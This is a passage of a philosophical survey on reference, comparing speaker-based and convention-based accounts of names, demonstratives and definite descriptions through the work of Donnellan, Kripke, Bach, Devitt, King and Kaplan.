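| "That man is a genius." | She points at Gaudí. | Gaudí | Gaudí's | Referring, with a pointing phrase |
| "The architect is a genius." | She nods toward Gaudí, having watched him with the mason. | Gaudí | Gaudí's | Referring (referential use) |
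| "The architect is a genius." | She is admiring the façade and has no idea who designed it. | Nobody in particular | Those of whoever designed the church | Singling out by description (attributive use) |
| "A genius designed this church." | She has Gaudí in mind but is not trying to tell Pau who it was. | Nobody in particular | Those of anyone who designed the church | Alluding |

The two remarks about "the architect" use the same words, so the words alone cannot determine how we classify them. The remark with the name is straightforward only because Pau already knows of Gaudí. If Pau had never heard of Gaudí, we would have to ask whether hearing a name is enough to let someone think about its bearer, as it seems to be for the person who asks "Who is Feynman?"

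"A genius designed this church" is the subtlest of the five. Núria has a particular man in mind, Gaudí, and Pau may well realize that she has someone in mind. Bach calls such a use specific but not referential, because Pau isn't in a position to know which man it is and Núria doesn't intend him to think of that man. Bach distinguishes knowing that a person has something in mind from thinking of it oneself, so he denies that Pau can think of Gaudí merely as "the person Núria has in mind". If that were enough, anyone could think of whatever anybody else was thinking of, just by putting together a similar phrase.

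Another problem is how Pau gets from "the architect" to Gaudí when Núria nods toward him. On Bach's account, "the" with a singular noun signals uniqueness. Since there is obviously more than one architect, Pau looks for the one Núria has in mind and expects him to think of too. Devitt objects in *Referential Descriptions* that this assumes what Bach needs to explain, namely why a hearer would suppose that the speaker means the particular thing she has in mind. Devitt himself holds that "the" is ambiguous and that one of its meanings is referential by convention.

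Devitt's complaint has some merit. The meaning of "that" includes an instruction for the hearer to look for something the speaker is indicating, and Bach needs to explain why hearers do the same with "the" if its meaning includes no such instruction. But the two philosophers disagree only about how the remark works. Both hold that in the referential case Núria makes a singular statement about Gaudí.

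### What a speaker has to intend

Whether Núria refers Pau to Gaudí depends on what she intends Pau to do. Philosophers who follow Grice try to explain all facts about reference by intentions of this kind, and Harris (2017), in *Speaker Reference and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the analysis of meaning from which they start. On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends:

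- that the audience respond in a certain way
- that the audience recognize this intention
- that the audience respond in that way on the basis of recognizing it

When Núria says "That man is a genius", she wants Pau's response to include thinking of Gaudí. She also wants him to see that she wants this, and to think of Gaudí for that reason. If she left a photograph of Gaudí where Pau would find it, he might think of Gaudí without suspecting that she had meant him to, and she would not have referred him to anyone. When she says "A genius designed this church", she does not intend Pau to think of Gaudí at all, so she has no such intention for him to recognize or respond to.

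Harris argues that a theory based on speakers' intentions can explain why people can't use any word to refer to anything, without saying that meaning must follow convention. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty claims to use a word this freely when he says "there's glory for you" and insists he meant that there was a nice knock-down argument. But it is irrational, or perhaps impossible, to intend what one believes cannot happen, and a speaker who gives an audience no evidence of what he means can hardly expect to be understood. Conventional words usually provide that evidence, but people also rely on other kinds, as when they speak indirectly or figuratively.

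This reply helps the speaker view because it explains why Núria cannot ordinarily refer Pau to Gaudí by saying "the teapot". It also gives conventions much the same role that Pepp gave them, which is to help listeners. It explains less about a speaker confused enough to expect "the teapot" to work, because the limit Harris describes depends on what the speaker believes.

Harris's main argument would remove the expression from Bach's list of four. He is responding to Stephen Neale, who proposed that a person who refers with an expression must have an intention that represents an occurrence of that expression as standing in a certain relation to the referent. Neale saw that this creates a problem, because linguists believe that sentences contain some expressions nobody pronounces. In "Malik promised Kate to turn off the stove", for example, Malik is the one who is supposed to turn off the stove.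 On the standard theory, "to turn off" has a silent subject, written PRO, which depends on "Malik". Most English speakers have never heard of PRO, so they do not seem to have any intentions about it. Neale suggested that speakers have unconscious intentions about silent expressions.

Harris argues that speakers cannot have intentions about silent expressions, because the parts of the mind that form beliefs and intentions have almost no access to the part that builds the grammatical structure of sentences. He points to sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Readers typically stumble over this sentence even when they know in advance that it is misleading, so their knowledge does not seem to affect how they analyze its grammar. Nor can a speaker decide that "promised", just this once, will make Kate responsible for the stove. Harris concludes that there is no interesting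 sense in which speakers refer *with* expressions of any kind. In his view, speakers refer to things, and their words are partial evidence of which singular proposition they want to communicate.

The step from silent expressions to all expressions is questionable. Harris himself grants that a speaker can stop to choose between "driver" and "chauffeur", and Núria can surely intend Pau to think of Gaudí because she has said "Gaudí". Neale's proposal could therefore be right about the words people pronounce, though it would then need a separate account for the silent ones. In any case, Núria needs a word or a gesture to get Pau to think of Gaudí. The disagreement is about whether the expression is part of what referring is or only a means of making the speaker's intention plain.

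### Whether "a great architect" can refer

Charles Chastain argued in 1975 that indefinite descriptions can refer, because later pronouns pick up their referents. Suppose Núria says, "A great architect designed this church. He is standing by the door." "He" seems to refer to Gaudí and to get its referent from "a great architect", since nothing else in the conversation has introduced him. If a pronoun takes over the referent of an earlier phrase, the earlier phrase must have had one.

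However, pronouns follow indefinites just as easily when the speaker has no particular person in mind. A couple who come home to a broken window might say, "A burglar got in last night. He came through the kitchen." Here "he" seems to mean something like "the burglar who got in", used attributively. Chastain's defender can reply that "a burglar" does not refer but "a great architect" does, because Núria is thinking of somebody. But then the evidence that the phrase refers is what Núria has in mind, and the pronoun adds little to that evidence.

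Cases where the speaker is mistaken also count against Chastain. Suppose Núria has Gaudí in mind, but another great architect designed the church and is now at home in bed. "A great architect designed this church" is still true. If "a great architect" had referred to Gaudí, she would have said, falsely, that Gaudí designed the church. Her mistake affects only the second sentence, where she tries to direct Pau to a particular man. Chastain's examples do show that an indefinite can set up a reference in the next sentence, which is one reason people so readily hear the indefinite itself as referring.

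### Allan's wider definition

Allan, a linguist, would count all five of Núria's remarks as referring to Gaudí. He defines referring as a speaker's use of an expression in the course of talking about what it denotes. On this definition, a person who says "A great architect designed this church" in front of the Sagrada Família refers to Gaudí, to the church and even to the fact that Gaudí designed it, whether or not they know the architect's name. Likewise, "The person who designed Stonehenge was a genius" refers to the designer, whoever that was, just as well as "The architect of La Sagrada Família was a genius" refers to Gaudí.

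Allan claims that his definition is close to ordinary usage and supports this with sentences from large collections of English texts. In one, Mr. Macmillan refers to previous negotiations, and in another a Polish coach refers to the omission of some stars from a competition. Neither man is talking about a person or a physical object, yet any ordinary reader would accept the word "refers". Allan does not deny that definite phrases differ from indefinite ones, or names from descriptions. He thinks that labels such as "alluding" and "describing" mark those differences poorly, and he cannot see why singular propositions should have a special status.

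Allan also points out that speakers and hearers often have different ideas of what they are talking about. If the Archbishop of Canterbury offers Richard Dawkins a proof of God's existence and Dawkins replies that God does not exist, their conceptions of God are almost contradictory, but the conversation goes on. Allan concludes that a referent only has to count as the same for the purposes of the conversation.

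One of his examples is awkward for Bach. Sue tells Ed, "My husband's having an affair with his boss." Ed has met neither person, but he can distinguish them and go on talking about both. If Ed can think of the man only as "Sue's husband", it is doubtful whether he meets Bach's standard for thinking of the man himself. Bach might then have to say that Sue has not referred Ed to her husband, which few people would accept unless they were defending a theory.

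Allan's definition also has an awkward consequence for the forecaster of 1960. If "talking about" covers whoever fits a description, then the forecaster seems to have referred to Goldwater four years before his nomination. If it doesn't, Allan has to explain why the Stonehenge remark refers to the designer. The definition relies on the notion of talking about something, which is roughly as unclear as referring.

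Much of this disagreement is verbal. Allan and Bach can agree about whose talents make each of Núria's remarks true, and about what Pau has to do to understand it. How widely we define reference also doesn't settle the choice between the speaker view and the conventional view. Allan accepts Strawson's dictum and agrees with Bach that speaker's reference has four terms. He adds that if it makes any sense to say that an expression refers, that is because speakers use it, typically or on occasion, to refer.

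However, the definition affects which cases count as evidence. The forecaster did not have Goldwater in mind, but the meaning of his words, together with what the Republicans did in 1964, picked Goldwater out. If this is reference, a conventional theorist can cite many references in which the speaker had no intention about the individual referred to. If it is not, as Bach and Donnellan think, these cases are not evidence about what determines reference, and the conventional theorist needs other support.

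Names and pointing phrases are a better test, because all parties agree that Núria refers to Gaudí when she says "Gaudí is a genius". Bach's condition requires her to express a singular proposition about him, but it leaves open whether the name itself already referred to Gaudí or whether only Núria did, by using it. Bach relies on a separate argument, from non-referring uses of such words, for his claim that much so-called linguistic reference is only speakers' reference. *Singular Terms, Reference and Methodology in Semantics* takes up that argument.

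## Evidence from grammar and regular usage

### Uses that pick out no individual

The sentence "Many Kennedys have died tragically" contains a name, but the name does not stand for any particular Kennedy. Bach thinks that sentences like this give us reason to doubt whether names refer even in ordinary remarks such as "Gaudí is a genius". In *Singular Terms, Reference and Methodology in Semantics* (2006), the philosopher Jeffrey King sets out Bach's argument and replies to it. The argument concerns three kinds of expression that people ordinarily use to talk about one thing:

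- Names. "Glenn is a good architect" is about Glenn, but "There are hundreds of O'Learys in Dublin" is not about any one O'Leary.
- Indexicals, the usual name for words like "I" and "today". "I went surfing" is about the speaker, but "Never put off to tomorrow what you can do today" is not about the day on which somebody says it.
- Phrases with "that". "That dog is smart" is about a dog, but "Everyone who survives a heart attack never forgets that moment" is not about one moment, since each survivor remembers a different one.

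If "today" only ever meant the day of utterance, the advice "Never put off until tomorrow what you can do today" would apply only to the day on which someone said it. So the usual theories of words like "today" do not cover all their uses.

Bach then compares names with definite descriptions. On Russell's theory, "the architect" is a quantifier, like "every architect", yet Núria can use it to refer Pau to Gaudí. So even when speakers use an expression to refer, the expression itself may not refer. Perhaps "Gaudí" also has a meaning other than standing for a man, and people merely use the name to refer to him. Bach does not regard this as a proof. King treats it as a challenge to anyone who thinks that names refer, since they have to explain why we should treat names differently from descriptions.

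### Three responses to the challenge

King thinks there are three ways to respond when an expression has both referring and non-referring uses. We can look for a single meaning that accounts for all of them. We can say that the expression is ambiguous, with one meaning for each kind of use. Or we can explain some of the uses partly by pragmatics, meaning what speakers convey beyond what their words mean. Bach proposes a pragmatic explanation of the referring uses, but one could equally explain the other uses pragmatically and keep the view that the expression refers.

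All three responses are too easy. Someone could invent a single meaning for "bank" by saying that it stands for riverbanks or financial institutions, depending on the speaker's intention, and nobody would take this as evidence that "bank" is unambiguous. Kripke had warned that claims of ambiguity are just as easy to make, because they can rescue almost any theory from a counterexample. King therefore asks for independent evidence in each case.

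For names, he first sets aside two kinds of example. "Dan Quayle is no Jack Kennedy" is not literal, and "Leningrad became St. Petersburg in 1991" follows a pattern that works in few other cases. For example, if Oriana's parents named her at three o'clock, it would be odd to say that she became Oriana at three. In the remaining sentences, such as those about the Kennedys and the O'Learys, the name works as a common noun, much as "pigs" does in "There are hundreds of pigs in Dublin."

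King argues that names are ambiguous between this use and the ordinary one. He points to the words that can pick them up later in a sentence:

- "Many Jeff Kings live in LA and Oriana knows one."
- "Jeff King lives in LA and Oriana knows him."

"One" refers back to a common noun, as in "Many dentists live in LA and Oriana knows one," while "him" refers back to an expression for a particular man. So the two uses of "Jeff King" belong to different grammatical categories, and King thinks this is some reason to give them different meanings.

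They also behave differently when we consider what might have been true. "Doug Stanley lacks a name" is false but might have been true, since his parents might never have named him. "Every Doug Stanley lacks a name" is also false, but it does not seem that it might have been true, because nobody counts as *a* Doug Stanley without having that name. King admits that this sentence can also be read as being about the people actually called Doug Stanley, and that on this reading it might have been true. His test depends on the other reading, which is probably more natural.

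These tests show that the two uses differ, but "ambiguous" may be too strong a word for the difference. Speakers have to learn the two meanings of "bank" separately, but a teacher who first meets the name "Zelda" on Monday can complain on Tuesday that there are three Zeldas in the class. English seems to have a general rule for turning a name into a noun that applies to its bearers. If so, the noun depends on the name, and we understand "Many Kennedys have died tragically" because we know that certain people already have the name. The sentence is then no reason to doubt that "Kennedy" ordinarily refers.

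### Names as predicates

In 1973 Tyler Burge proposed that a name's use as a common noun is its basic use. On his view a name is a predicate, an expression that is true of things, as "dog" is true of dogs. "Glenn Bunting" is true of anyone who has received that name in an appropriate way. This explains why we can say "There are hundreds of O'Learys in Dublin". When a name appears on its own, as in "Glenn Bunting is happy", Burge says that it acts as a demonstrative and a predicate together, like "that book".

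King finds two ways of taking this proposal. It could mean that the sentence contains an unpronounced "that" or "this" in front of the name. But then these two sentences should be equally good:

- "That Glenn Bunting is happy but this one isn't."
- "Glenn Bunting is happy but this one isn't."

If there are two Glenn Buntings in the room, the version with "that" is fine but the other is not, although the only supposed difference is that one word is unpronounced. It does not help to say that "one" never works after a hidden word, because some linguists think "Dogs are kind" has an unpronounced word before "dogs", and "Dogs are kind, but this one isn't" is good English. King adds that other singular nouns do not behave as Burge's theory says names do, since we cannot point at a dog and say "Dog is kind."

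Evidence from other languages supports Burge somewhat better. Catalan speakers ordinarily put an article before a person's name, as in "la Núria". Perhaps English has a silent word in the same place. But an article in front of a name may not affect what the name means. Bontly (2005), in *Conversational Implicature and the Referential Use of Descriptions*, points out that we say "the Golden Gate Bridge" but "London Bridge", and that the difference appears to be only stylistic.

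Burge may instead have meant only that a name on its own, with no hidden word, contributes to a claim in the way that a phrase with "that" does. King replies that the theory would then give names two meanings, since "surfboard" and "that surfboard" do not mean the same thing. This would make it another version of the ambiguity view rather than an alternative to it.

Bach's own theory faces a similar objection. He holds that a name on its own, such as "Aristotle", means the same as "the bearer of 'Aristotle'". But in "Many Kennedys have died tragically", the name expresses only the property of bearing it, because "many the bearer of 'Kennedys'" makes no sense. King concludes that Bach has not given names a single meaning either. Bach could fairly reply that the two meanings are very close, but King doubts that this is an advantage when both theories need a separate rule for each use.

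A more damaging problem is that "Aristotle bears a name" should be trivial on Bach's theory, since it would mean that the bearer of "Aristotle" bears a name. It does not sound trivial, because Aristotle might have gone without one. Bach can reply that people normally use names to convey singular propositions, so we hear the sentence as a claim about the man himself and the trivial meaning is hard to notice. King objects that we cannot hear the trivial meaning even when we try. This objection is serious because Bach's challenge is much less pressing without a plausible account of what names mean if they do not refer.

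### Phrases with "that" and words like "today"

King treats phrases with "that" differently. In a 2001 book, he gave them a single meaning to cover both "That dog is smart" and the sentence about heart attacks. As independent evidence, he argued that all uses of the phrases share a distinctive feature of meaning, and that the phrases differ from definite descriptions in the same ways whether or not the speaker is referring to anything. His theory makes these phrases quantifiers, so on this point he is closer to Bach than to the conventional view. When he concludes that some expressions do refer, he mentions names and indexicals but not phrases with "that". This is surprising, because pointing at a dog and saying "that dog" seems to be a plain case of reference.

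King prefers a pragmatic explanation for indexicals, but he applies it to the uses that do not refer. Someone might say on December 31, "Today is always the biggest party day of the year." The remark is about every December 31, not the present one. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg tried to explain this with the ordinary meaning of "today". He suggested that the purposes of a conversation determine what counts as a single thing, and that here all the December 31s count as one day, to which "today" refers.

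King objects that if Nunberg were right, a person who said "It is cloudy today" on December 31 should be able to mean that every December 31 is cloudy, but nobody can mean that. The same objection applies to the suggestion that "today" is ambiguous, because a second meaning should then be available in ordinary sentences, as both meanings of "bank" are.

Small changes in wording can also remove the unusual readings. A condemned prisoner can say, "I am traditionally allowed to order whatever I like for my last meal," and be talking about condemned prisoners in general. If he says "always" instead of "traditionally", he seems to be describing a series of last meals of his own. The general reading also disappears if we replace "I" with the prisoner's name. King thinks that readings this fragile probably have a pragmatic explanation.

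This is the least secure of his three verdicts. He acknowledges that a pragmatic explanation must still account for why these readings need a word like "traditionally" and why names do not readily produce them. This dependence on particular words could equally be a sign of a grammatical rule that nobody has yet stated. But King's suggestion that the readings somehow arise from the usual rules for "I" and "today" is plausible. The prisoner's remark seems to work because "I" directs the audience to the man speaking, and they then think of the kind of person he is. If so, the unusual use of "I" depends on its use to refer, and is not evidence against it.

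### Devitt's argument from regular use

King assumes throughout, for the sake of argument, that definite descriptions are only quantifiers, an assumption Devitt rejects. In *Referential Descriptions and Conversational Implicatures* (2007), Devitt accepts that people can use almost any quantifier to refer, and he discusses an example from Stephen Neale. Smith is the only student in Jones's seminar, and everyone knows it. Jones gives a party and only Smith comes. When a colleague asks how it went, Jones says gloomily, "Well, everyone taking my seminar turned up," and the colleague understands that only Smith came. No one would conclude that "everyone taking my seminar" has a second meaning on which it stands for Smith. Grice's theory of conversation explains the remark as an implicature, something a speaker conveys without the words meaning it.

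Jones needs an unusual setting to be understood in this way, but a person who says "The table is covered with books" does not. People say such things constantly, and Devitt guesses that the vast majority of definite descriptions in ordinary talk are referential, leaving aside superlatives and phrases that refer back to something already mentioned. He argues that such a strong regularity is good evidence of a convention, and therefore that "the" has a referential meaning as well as the one Russell described. In *Overlooking Conventions*, Devitt (2021) generalizes this method because he thinks we should find out what words mean by looking for regular ways of using them, not by consulting people's intuitions about meaning.

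However, a use can be regular without being part of a word's meaning. Bontly gives the example "Some members of the department enjoyed the talk", which normally conveys that some did not. Most followers of Grice deny that this is part of what "some" means, since the speaker can add that they all did. Hearers have drawn the same conclusion so often that they no longer need to work it out. Bontly thinks the referential use of "the" could be a habit of this kind.

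Devitt replies that the table is a harder case. If the speaker had made the general claim that Russell's theory assigns to the sentence, she would have said that there is exactly one table in the world and that it is covered with books, which she obviously doesn't believe. Adding a fuller description, or restricting the claim to tables in a particular place, may not help, because she can succeed in talking about the table even if she knows too little about it to supply the description or the restriction, or is wrong about where it is. If there is no general claim that she could plausibly have made, it is hard to see how she could use one to convey the singular proposition.

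Bach accepts this criticism of the theory that referential uses are implicatures, but says it does not apply to his own view, on which the speaker does not convey the singular proposition through a general one. Devitt maintains in his 2021 book that Bach has still not explained how the hearer would then get from the words to the right table.

### Standardized and conventional uses

Bach's main answer to the argument from regularity is that a use can become routine in two ways. Bach (1995) explains the difference in *Standardization vs. Conventionalization*, in a dispute about sentences like "I order you to leave". A conventional use has its force only because people share a belief that it counts as having it. For example, raising a hand at an auction would not be a bid if nobody took it for one. With a standardized use, the audience could work out what the speaker is doing without any such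 belief, and precedent only makes this quicker. "Why don't you leave?" is literally a question, but we hear it at once as a request. Someone who had never heard this use could still infer that the speaker wants them to leave.

Bach puts referential descriptions in the same class. We are so accustomed to speakers using "the table" to direct us to a particular table that we think of that table immediately, but the phrase has not acquired a second meaning.

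Devitt thinks dead metaphors refute this way of drawing the line. Marga Reimer, who defended a similar position, gives the example of "incensed". The verb "incense" once meant only to perfume with incense, and people began to use it figuratively for making somebody angry, presumably because both involve burning. Many speakers can still work out the connection, and the rest could easily learn it. Yet "very angry" is now one of the meanings of "incensed". So a use can be a convention even if an audience could infer what the speaker means by it.

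This is a good objection to Bach's test as he states it, but it does not show that "the" has acquired a separate referential meaning, as "incensed" acquired the meaning "angry". Bontly suggests a difference between the two words. A child who learns that "incensed" means angry probably knows nothing about incense and has to learn this use as a separate fact. A child who has grasped that "the" belongs with words like "some" and "all" might be able to understand its referential use without learning anything more about the word. On this account, the way speakers acquire the use matters, not whether a clever person could reconstruct its origin.

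### Observations that could separate the two views

If Bontly is right about the difference, studies of children could provide evidence. If children went through a stage of understanding "The man over there is drunk" but not "The next Pope will probably be Italian", that would suggest that they learn the two uses separately, provided they could already understand general claims made in other words. Bach finds it hard to believe that anyone could know only one of the uses, the way someone might know "table" as a word for furniture but not for rows and columns of figures. Bontly acknowledges that his account of how children learn "the" is a conjecture.

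Recordings of ordinary conversation could also help show whether "the" has a referential meaning. Devitt points out that a speaker who refers with a description could nearly always have used a name, a pronoun or a phrase with "that". If "the" had no referential meaning, he argues, people would rarely refer with descriptions. Bontly answers that they often have good reasons to do so. A jar of pickles has no name, and pointing at a man in church may be rude. A driver who says "This car is out of gas" seems to suggest changing to another car, so "The car is out of gas" is better. But Bontly concedes that the case for a referential meaning would be considerably stronger if people also referred with descriptions when they had no such reason. Researchers could count such cases, though Devitt admits that neither he nor Bach has done the field work.

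Other languages have seemed to offer a more direct test. If "the" has two meanings, we might expect some languages to have a separate word for each. Bach knew of no such language in 2007 and thought this would be an enormous coincidence if Devitt were right. Devitt now cites work from 2008 by Felipe Amaral, who found languages with two definite articles whose uses roughly match the two proposed meanings. Amaral also argued that the test assumes the wrong kind of ambiguity. The two meanings of "bank" are unrelated, so it would be strange if many languages used one word for both. But the meanings of "foot" in "the foot of a person" and "the foot of a mountain" are related, so it would not be surprising if other languages also used one word for both. Two meanings of "the" would presumably be related too. If Amaral is right, languages with a single definite article are not evidence against Devitt,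 while languages with two give him some support.

The history of English slightly strengthens Devitt's case. "The" descends from a demonstrative, so its use for pointing things out may well be as old as any other. Devitt thinks this matters because Bach's explanation needs the general meaning to have come first, and only regular use could have established that meaning. Bach replies that "the" may have had a general meaning all along, which speakers exploited in both uses. In any case, a word's origin is weak evidence of its current meaning, as "incensed" illustrates.

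Bach's best evidence comes from phrases that do not contain "the". "Caesar's wife" and "Italy's capital city" have both referential and attributive uses, and an ambiguity in "the" cannot explain this unless possessives contain a hidden "the". A general explanation of how people refer with descriptions would cover these phrases without any extra assumption. Devitt could posit a similar convention for possessives, but his theory would then need two conventions, while Bach's needs only one kind of inference.

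Grammar also poses a problem for Devitt's claim that a referential "the table" works very much like "that table". Bontly notes that "that" can be the subject of a sentence on its own, as in "That is dirty", whereas "The is dirty" is not a sentence. So we cannot explain the reference of "the table" by saying that "the" picks out an object and "table" describes it. Devitt can still hold that the phrase as a whole refers, but the comparison with "that" supports his view less than it seems to. Bach points out that it supports his view even less if King is right that phrases with "that" are quantifiers.

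Neale, once the leading defender of Russell's theory against Devitt, came to think in 2004 that the argument from convention was a good one, and tried to combine the two positions. In his proposal, a referential use of "the F" invites the hearer to complete the description with the object itself. "The F is G" then comes to this, where *a* is the object the speaker has in mind:

- there is exactly one thing that is F and is identical to *a*, and it is G

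This claim has the form of Russell's analysis, but since only *a* can be identical to *a*, it is true just when *a* is F and *a* is G. Devitt objects that it is really a singular proposition written in Russell's form, and he seems to be right. Once both sides accept that people regularly use "the F" to make such a claim, little is left to dispute except whether to call the regularity part of the meaning of "the".

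### What grammar leaves open

Even if Devitt is right, his argument establishes only part of what the conventional view requires. He describes a convention of using "the table" to express a thought about a particular table, and a causal link, such as the speaker's having seen the table, connects the thought to it. The convention is part of English, but it does not determine which table the thought is about. Bach appeals to the same kind of link to explain which table the *speaker* refers to. Evidence about regular use could at most show that the phrase refers to the table too.

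King's tests have a similar limit. They give good evidence that in "Jeff King lives in LA and Oriana knows him" the name works as an expression for one man, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks names are really nouns or disguised descriptions. But the sentence has the same grammar whichever Jeff King the speaker is talking about, so its grammar doesn't explain why a particular remark is about the philosopher and not another Jeff King in Los Angeles.

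## Cases in which the speaker's intention and the words disagree

When people use the name "Jeff King", they nearly always have in mind someone who bears it. Ordinary remarks therefore can't show whether the name or the speaker determines whom a remark is about. Philosophers have looked instead at mistakes, in which a speaker wants to talk about one thing but the words, in their usual meaning, fit something else or nothing.

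### The man with the martini glass

In a well-known example from Donnellan, a guest at a party sees an interesting-looking man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass holds only water, but Donnellan thinks the guest has still asked a question about that man, and that anyone who knows him can answer it. He contrasts this with a case in which the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party and asks his informant the same question. If the informant was wrong, the chairman has not asked about anyone. Donnellan calls the guest's use of the description referential and the chairman's attributive.

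Orders work in a similar way. Suppose you ask a friend to bring you the book on the table, and the book you want is lying beside the table. Your friend can bring that book and ask whether it is the one you meant. But suppose instead that you ask because you have just heard that somebody put a book on your antique table, where nothing should be. Then only a book on the table will do, and if there is none, your friend cannot obey the order.

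Donnellan thinks a speaker can refer to something even with a description that is very wrong. Someone who sees a figure in the distance asks, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" If the man is carrying an umbrella, the speaker has still referred to him. If the figure is a rock, Donnellan thinks the speaker has referred to the rock, although it would be misleading to answer "No, that is not the professor of history." He thinks reference really fails only if nothing was there at all, perhaps only a trick of the light, because then the speaker cannot say of anything, "That is what I was referring to."

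Strawson suggested that listeners who hear "The United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties" silently correct the description and then judge the corrected remark. Donnellan replied that no single correction is the right one. Listeners could substitute "the United States Congress" or "the lower house of the United States Congress", and they can choose between these only by working out what the speaker was referring to. Once they have worked that out, they can judge the remark without correcting it.

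This reply makes the martini case strong evidence that *speakers* can refer to things their words do not fit. But it doesn't follow that the phrase "the man drinking a martini" referred to the man with the water. A follower of Russell can agree with Donnellan about what the guest asked, which is all that Donnellan's examples are about.

### Raking the leaves

Kripke discusses this kind of disagreement in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, where he describes his conclusions as methodological rather than substantive. In his main example, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." In their language, "Jones" names Jones and has never named Smith. Yet in some sense both have referred to Smith, and if Smith is raking the leaves, the second speaker has said something true about him. Nobody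 would conclude that "Jones" also has a meaning on which it refers to Smith.

Kripke explains the case by two intentions. Each speaker has a general intention to use "Jones" for a certain man, its bearer, whenever the name comes up, and this determines the name's semantic referent. Each also has a specific intention to talk about the man in view on this occasion, and this determines the speaker's referent. Speakers normally believe that both intentions pick out the same man, and they are usually right. Sometimes there is only one intention, as when someone asks in a letter how Jones is getting on and just wants to talk about whoever the name stands for.

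Kripke thought that Donnellan's two uses of descriptions might be the same two situations. The chairman wants to know about whoever fits the description, while the guest wants to know about a man she can see, who she believes fits it. If so, the martini case needs no special theory of "the", because the same thing happens with names.

To support this, Kripke proposed testing a supposed counterexample to a theory of some English expression by asking whether it would also arise in a community whose language is like English except that the theory is true of it by stipulation. In this case, the members of the community agree to use "the" just as Russell's theory describes. They will still sometimes mistake water for gin at parties. A guest who believes that exactly one man is drinking a martini, and who wants to ask about him, will say "the man drinking a martini" even if he is drinking water,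 and her friends will know whom she means. Since misdescription would occur even in a language for which Russell's theory was correct, its occurrence in English is no evidence that the theory is wrong about English.

Kripke's test is convincing, but it shows only that misdescriptions are neutral evidence, since people would also misdescribe things in a community that had stipulated a referential meaning for "the". And a community that stipulated Russell's meaning might not keep it. If its members constantly used "the table" to talk about a particular table, their children might well learn this as the ordinary use, and after a few generations it could be a convention like any other. Devitt's argument for a referential meaning starts from such successful everyday uses rather than from mistakes, so Kripke's test does not affect it.

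Kripke's observation about pronouns also bears more directly on whether we need two kinds of reference. A man sees a woman with a companion, takes the companion for her husband and says, "Her husband is kind to her." The companion is actually her lover, and her husband's cruelty drove her to him. A listener might reply, "No, he isn't. The man you're referring to isn't her husband." Another might say, "He is kind to her, but he isn't her husband." Both replies are natural, although "he" refers to the husband in the first and the lover in the second. Because listeners can use "he" for either the man the words describe or the man the speaker meant, it is hard to describe the conversation properly with only one kind of reference.

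### Which referent explains the other

Bianchi points out that the speaker view would be circular if it took over Kripke's distinction and explained semantic reference as what speakers usually refer to. Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the thing that the speaker wants to talk about *and believes to be the semantic referent*, so the explanation would already rely on the notion of semantic reference.

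One of Donnellan's examples suggests how to define speaker's reference without mentioning semantic reference. A visitor wants to see a man who has seized the throne, and she firmly believes he is a usurper. She asks his followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" She refers to the man without believing that he is the king, and Donnellan thinks she would succeed in referring to him even if his followers did not believe it either. Kripke left such cases out of his definition for simplicity and compared them to irony. But a defender of the speaker view can take them as a reason to drop the definition's requirement about belief. The speaker's referent would then be whatever the speaker intends the audience to think of.

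In an earlier paper, *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination*, Pepp asks what makes the specific intention an intention about Smith. One possibility is that Smith fits a description the speakers have in mind, such as "the man over there". The other is that Smith caused the remark in the right way, by being the person they saw. The two answers differ if the figure in the distance is a rock that a speaker mistakes for a man. The rock does not fit the description "the man I am looking at", but it still caused the remark.

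Pepp argues that if the causal answer is right, it completely explains how people refer to things. We can still define the semantic referent as whatever the words would pick out by themselves, but that notion would then be artificial and would not help explain what the speaker did. This is plausible for descriptions. Suppose the only person drinking a martini is a woman's husband, who is in the next room and whom the guest has never seen. The fact that the phrase fits him does not explain why the guest said it or how her friends understood her.

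It is much less plausible for names. The two neighbors said "Jones" because they took the man for Jones and "Jones" is Jones's name. When Smith turns round, they will say "Oh, it isn't Jones, it's Smith", although they have been watching the same man. They are correcting their choice of word, and the correction makes sense only if the name belonged to Jones while they were using it to talk about Smith. So an account of the raking case needs the speakers' intention to explain whom they were talking about, but it also needs an established name to explain their mistake.

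### Pointing at the wrong picture

Unlike a name, the word "that" has no bearer, so speakers make a different kind of mistake with it. In an example from Kaplan, a speaker points behind him, without turning round, at the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung. He says, in effect, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." But someone has replaced Carnap's picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice president. Kaplan originally held that the speaker had said something false about the picture of Agnew.

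In "Afterthoughts" (1989) Kaplan changed his general theory, but the change does not directly reverse this verdict. Seltzer reports in *Demonstrative Reference* that Kaplan now thought a "directing intention", aimed at a thing the speaker perceives, determines reference. Pointing only helps the audience, "like speaking more slowly and loudly". But the speaker in Kaplan's own example has his back to the picture, so this claim does not directly apply to him.

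Marga Reimer gives the example of a woman who returns to her shared office and sees her keys on the desk beside her officemate's. She reaches for her own, grabs his by mistake and says, "These are mine." Her directing intention was aimed at her own keys, which she could see, so on Kaplan's later theory she seems to have said something true. Her officemate would disagree, and most people would probably side with him. Reimer concludes that what "these" refers to depends on the gesture, not the directing intention.

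Bach replies that Kaplan's theory relies on the wrong intention, and that reference depends on how the speaker intends the *audience* to identify the thing. The woman expects her officemate to think of the keys as the ones she has just grabbed, since he has no other way to identify them. The man with his back to the wall intends people to look at the picture he is pointing to. He believes that it is Carnap's, but he is not relying on them to recognize that. On Bach's account, the speakers therefore refer to the officemate's keys and to Agnew's picture, as they intended.

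Seltzer objects that nothing could count against a theory like this, because it counts whatever a speaker ends up pointing to as what the speaker "intended". By the same reasoning, he says, a person who says "Smith" with Jones in mind must have intended to refer to Smith. He adds that Bach also allows such an intention to fail when the audience does not identify the right thing, which seems to contradict the rest of the theory. But this part of Bach's position is consistent, because a speaker's intention might determine what the speaker refers to and still fail to get the hearer to identify it.

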